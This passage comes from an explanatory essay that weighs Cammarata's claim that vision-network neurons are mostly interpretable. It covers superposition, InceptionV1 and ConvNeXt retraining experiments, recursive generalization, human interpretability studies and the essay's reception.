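This leaves the other features in place, along with anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If one of Gorton's new curve features is real, removing it should weaken the responses of circle detectors in later layers when part of the circle has the feature's orientation. Removing a random direction of the same size should weaken them much less. A stricter comparison is to remove a blend of the two neighbouring curve detectors. If this has the same effect, the extracted feature adds nothing to what the neurons already explain.

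A successful edit doesn't by itself show that a direction is one of the network's own features. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 for making targeted changes to a language model's behavior, and the ordinary ones scored 0.72. An edit can work just because the direction overlaps with something the network uses.

The weights would provide more specific evidence. The weight from feature *i* to a later neuron *j*, at one position in the window, is

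$$w_{j,i} = \sum_n W_{j,n}\, d_{n,i}$$

where *W<sub>j,n</sub>* is the expanded weight from neuron *n* to neuron *j* and *d<sub>n,i</sub>* is that neuron's share of the feature's direction. Calculating this at every position gives a grid of weights like those between neurons. For a new curve feature and a later circle detector, the positive weights should lie where a curve of that orientation would fit on the circle.

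Researchers can also combine the weights *into* the neurons that make up the feature, although the ReLU makes this approximate. In the known circuit, rotating the preferred curve rotates the grid of weights from early curve detectors. A real detector for a missing orientation should therefore have a sharp arc of positive weights at that orientation, while a blend of the detectors for the two neighbouring orientations would probably have two overlapping arcs, one on each side.

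Evidence from later layers would be harder to interpret for an extracted cat feature in mixed4e. A later cat detector might combine a neuron that detects a V with one that detects fur. Removing the extracted feature would then weaken that detector even if mixed4e had no cat feature. The inputs to the two neurons would help distinguish these cases. If the cat feature already exists and mixed4e spreads it over both neurons, a common source in mixed4d should excite both, and silencing that source should weaken both neurons' responses to photographs of cats. If the neurons detect a V and fur separately, the inputs that drive one should have little effect on the other.

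## How layer size, architecture and training affect mixing

Researchers have to train new networks to find out whether a network would mix fewer features if it had more neurons or a different design. Silencing neurons and tracing weights can only show how an already trained network works. Cammarata has trained image networks of many sizes and reports that neurons in smaller layers don't combine more unrelated features. This is not what we would expect if a shortage of neurons causes mixing, as the toy models suggest.

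### What a shortage of neurons should do

A layer with too few neurons can use either broader concepts, such as vehicles instead of sports cars, or concepts that cut across each other. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and has to represent two kinds of vehicle and two kinds of cat. The column headings in the table list what the three neurons detect under each scheme.

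| In the image | Vehicle; cat; sports car | Vehicle; sports car or tabby; truck or Siamese |
|---|---|---|
| sports car | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| truck | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| tabby cat | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Siamese cat | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The two cats produce the same pattern when neurons represent broad concepts, but all four patterns are different when neurons are mixed. If every two concepts are either nested, like sports cars within vehicles, or completely separate, *n* on/off neurons can distinguish at most *n* kinds of thing, not counting those that activate no neuron. Mixing avoids this limit, so we might expect training to produce mixed neurons when neurons are scarce.

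However, concepts can cut across each other without being arbitrary. If the sports cars had racing stripes, the neuron for sports cars and tabbies could be a stripe detector and be just as useful to the layer. A V detector that responds to cats and cars is useful in the same way. Finding neurons in a small network that cut across object categories would therefore not confirm superposition.

Features that share a neuron because of random initial weights also do so more often in narrower layers, so finding more mixing in narrow layers wouldn't identify the cause either. Finding no extra mixing there would count against both explanations.

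### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata reports that when he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After the architecture was improved, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of them easily interpretable. He then trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found every version broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific kinds.

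It is unclear what range of neuron counts this covers. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the layer's width, so if "size" means the number of weights and only the width changed, the largest network would have about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, and a layer a seventeenth of that size would have about 60. Sixty on/off neurons could not tell 1,000 classes apart if their concepts were all nested or separate. Real activations vary in strength, which helps distinguish classes, but a network that small would still have to use overlapping concepts or make many more mistakes.

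The accuracy of the small networks therefore matters, but neither the essay's opening summary nor the press coverage gives it. If accuracy fell sharply, the small networks may have lost fine distinctions, and broad neurons would be expected. If accuracy held up, the information must have survived somewhere, and it would be worth checking whether combinations of neurons carry it.

### Which architectural changes mattered

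The essay describes the new network as an improved InceptionV1. DeepTech calls it ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, and names only one of its improvements, residual connections. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

where *x* is the input and *F* is what the block computes. InceptionV1 has no such connections, so each block's output is just *F*(*x*). If a late layer needs to know about fur texture detected early on, every layer in between has to spend some of its capacity passing that on. With residual connections, the information can go around the block, and the block's own neurons can detect something new. Training also becomes easier, because the gradient can reach early layers through the *x* term even when *F* passes little of it back.

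Cammarata's explanation is that architectural problems caused InceptionV1's later layers to "overflow". But that sounds a lot like a shortage of neurons, which superposition is supposed to be a response to. If residual connections free neurons from carrying old information, they relieve the shortage without making the model larger, so the superposition account would also predict cleaner neurons.

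The mixing may also have moved to the residual stream that connects the blocks, leaving the neurons clean. Linsefors suggested this arrangement for transformers, and it would fit the many splits that Bağcı and colleagues found in DINOv2.

ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in its normalisation, activation function and window sizes as well as in its residual connections. Its usual training recipe also differs, which can affect the neurons even if the training photographs are the same. A standard ConvNeXt block temporarily expands its channels fourfold, so a network with as many weights as InceptionV1 could have more neurons in its last layer. Making these changes to InceptionV1 one at a time, with the number of neurons fixed, would show which of them matter.

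### How anyone judged the neurons

Leiphone puts the old estimate of interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer at 5%, compared with 99% for the newer architecture. The architecture may not account for the whole increase, because the tools also changed, and Leiphone reports that many more of the original network's neurons became interpretable with the new tools.

| Network | Earlier tools | New tools |
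|---|---|---|
| original InceptionV1 | about 5% | much higher, but no figure reported |
| modernised network | no figure reported | 99–100% |

The effect of the architecture is the difference between the two figures in the last column, but one of them is missing. Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the difference is probably not zero.

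The criterion for "easily interpretable" is also missing. 网易's *OpenAI前大牛认错！误判AI近十年，90%神经元只干一件事* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents the 99% as Cammarata's estimate. None of the coverage identifies who judged the vision neurons or whether they knew which network each neuron came from. For language models, Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. He recommends treating any overall score as a rough indication.

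Even when a neuron is easy to label, the label may not describe what it does. 网易 describes a test by Cammarata's team on a language model that had answered, based on some clues, that Santa Claus had visited. Switching off 20 neurons labelled "Christmas" or "Santa Claus" left the probability of that answer at 76%, while switching off eight others reduced it to 6%. Labels based on the positive side of a neuron's response, such as "capital cities", had left out a role on the negative side.

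The last layer may be unusually easy to label in any case, because it feeds directly into the 1,000 class scores. A neuron there can be useful by responding to a single class, such as beagles, and most people would find that neuron easy to interpret. The disputed neurons are several layers earlier, in mixed4d and mixed4e. Cammarata says the modernised network is legible throughout, but the percentage covers only the last layer.

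### Ten neurons instead of 480

Cammarata also tested extreme scarcity of neurons by cutting mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining InceptionV1 from scratch, according to Leiphone. Nothing bypasses the layer, so all later layers depend on those ten neurons.

All ten were reportedly interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten curve detectors for different orientations, and two responded to round shapes. Leiphone treats this as a refutation of superposition because it says superposition predicts a mix of unrelated features.

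It isn't clear that superposition predicts that here. *Curve Detectors* reports that curve neurons fire at about 10% of positions. If the other neurons in mixed3b were similar, about 48 of the 480 would be active at a typical position. No readout could recover 48 independent strengths from ten neurons, even if it were given the list of active features. When features are this dense, the toy models drop the less important ones. A network that lost most of its fine detail and kept a few broad shape detectors would fit that reasonably well.

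A milder cut in a later layer would be a better test. Cats, cars and pianos are each absent from most photographs, so there is more to gain from packing them into the same neurons. Reducing mixed4e from 832 neurons to 200, for example, would create a shortage without making recovery hopeless. If the neurons still covered only broader versions of their old concepts, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixing.

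Researchers could train a simple readout to predict a curve's orientation from the activations of all ten neurons at one position. If the readout succeeded, the layer would still contain separate curve features as combinations of neurons, which labelling the neurons one at a time would have missed. Failure would mean that the network had merged the curve detectors into a broader concept.

### Recursive generalization

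Some neurons have responses that seem unrelated even in a large network, and broader concepts don't explain them. Cammarata proposes that they form through recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually expands from one concept into neighbouring ones. He writes that the idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, before he had watched neurons develop over training.

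Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that might begin by detecting the yellow flowers of oilseed rape. Its response extends to other yellow things by colour, to round things by shape, and to dogs because they stand in the flower field. Eventually the neuron responds to broccoli, which is green. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic.

The way training adjusts a ReLU neuron makes this kind of growth plausible. An image on which the neuron's total is negative has no effect on the neuron's weights, because the gradient there is zero. The neuron can therefore only learn from images that already activate it at least slightly. Consider a neuron that computes

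$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,\text{yellow} + 0.5\,\text{petals} + r\,\text{round} - 0.4)$$

with *r* initially 0.

| Image | Activation with *r* = 0 | Activation with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| yellow flower | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| yellow ball | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| broccoli | 0 | 0.1 |

At first the neuron responds weakly to yellow balls and not at all to broccoli. If responding more strongly to balls reduces the loss, training raises *r*. Broccoli then activates the neuron too, although no image of broccoli influenced the change. After that, training can strengthen or weaken the response to broccoli directly.

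The same mechanism also allows neurons to develop in a less orderly way. The weights are random at the start of training, so each neuron responds at least slightly to many unrelated concepts and could develop a stronger response to any of them. The gradient does not require the first two concepts a neuron learns to be neighbours.

Cammarata's evidence comes from retraining the original InceptionV1 and following the least legible neurons he could find, which he saw "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". Choosing these neurons was sensible because they are the most likely counterexamples. But people are good at finding reasons why two things belong together. Oilseed rape and broccoli, for instance, are closely related plants with similar clusters of buds, so someone could connect them without mentioning yellow or round things.

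Chains make this problem worse. If there are 10,000 concepts and each has 20 neighbours, there are 160,000 four-step paths from any concept, so unless the neighbourhoods overlap heavily, a short chain joins almost any two concepts. We would then learn very little about the neuron from finding a chain between cats and cars.

Recursive generalization is testable if it makes claims about the order of events. Researchers could save copies of a network throughout training and check whether yellow balls activated the neuron before broccoli did. If the neuron simply mixes two features, the response to broccoli could appear without any intermediate step. A stricter test would be to predict which neighbouring concepts a half-trained neuron is most likely to adopt, then compare those predictions with the finished neuron. If the predictions fit other neurons from the same layer almost as well, they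 are too vague to be useful.

Researchers could run a weaker test on a trained network by randomly swapping responses between neurons, so that one neuron's response to cats is grouped with another's response to pianos. The chains needed to connect the responses should then become longer. If they didn't, the real groupings would be no more coherent than random ones.

Even if recursive generalization passes these tests, it explains only how a neuron came to respond to unrelated things. Later layers would still have to distinguish flowers from broccoli, and the neuron's outgoing weights would still be ambiguous. Cammarata considers recursive generalization much less worrying than superposition, which is fair to the extent that a neuron's history helps predict what else it responds to. Under the *Zoom In* definition, though, a neuron that responds to unrelated things is still polysemantic.

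### Measurements with human participants

The most direct human measurements of interpretability in vision networks come from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023). In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they compared nine networks using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, the same design as InceptionV1, and the most recent ones seemed to do worse. These results seem to contradict Cammarata, who, according to Leiphone, told readers who questioned him online that better-performing models are easier to interpret.

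Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing is right half the time, so a higher score means the examples helped people predict the unit's behavior.

This has little to do with whether a neuron mixes features. If the examples for 4e:55 show cats and car fronts, a participant will correctly pick a car front over a bookshelf, whatever the reason the neuron responds to both cats and cars. A polysemantic neuron with two clear meanings can therefore score as well as a pure one, while a pure detector for a subtle texture may score badly. The finding shows that typical examples explain the units of newer networks no better than those of older ones, not that newer networks mix more features.

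The experiment's results are still hard to reconcile with Cammarata's finding that the ConvNeXt design is almost completely interpretable, because the nine networks included a ConvNeXt. Outdated feature visualisation can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment also used ordinary photographs as examples, and people did better with those than with synthetic images.

Some of the disagreement may come from what each side sampled. Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from many layers, and Cammarata's percentage is for the last one. Zimmermann's participants also had only a few example images, whereas Cammarata could study a neuron's connections for as long as he liked. Cammarata's comparison is better suited to isolating the effect of architecture, because it held size and training data fixed, while Zimmermann's nine networks differed in all three. But the participants' answers were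 scored against the network's activations, which is a much firmer standard than a researcher's impression that a neuron makes sense. Running the same task on Cammarata's retrained networks would combine both advantages.

### The reception of the essay

The first reactions were enthusiastic. The OpenAI researcher roon called the essay a major moment in the history of science, Leiphone reports. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with his employer, Goodfire.

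The critics mostly doubted how much follows from the essay. Potts said the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Hilton complained that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Even his very low estimate of how much researchers understand is compatible with most of Cammarata's percentages, because one can name nearly every neuron in a network without knowing how the neurons work together. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and said he wasn't offering a full solution.

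Nanda's objection to the word "readable" applies most directly to the vision results, because a figure of 99–100% means little without a standard for what counts as readable. Leiphone explains that by "clean" Cammarata means a coherent organisation that people can read, so a clean network could still contain many neurons with several meanings. When Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop asked whether cleanness could be measured formally, Cammarata replied that this wouldn't be hard and suggested ablations and blind tests. Such a measure would answer much of Nanda's objection, although the essay warns against relying on a single score.

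DeepTech points out that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support, so one essay isn't enough to overturn it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but returned to the reasons for studying networks, which include anticipating unexpected behavior outside the training data. This matters for the vision neurons because a description based on ImageNet photographs may not hold for other kinds of image.

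Studies of language models published in November 2026 support part of Cammarata's case. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, although their test would not detect a neuron that contributed them on separate occasions. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token, a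 word or piece of a word, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results don't settle the cases in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. A low average rate of mixing would also be weak evidence about 4e:55, because researchers singled it out for looking strange, and even if mixed neurons were rare, we would expect to find them among the famous examples.
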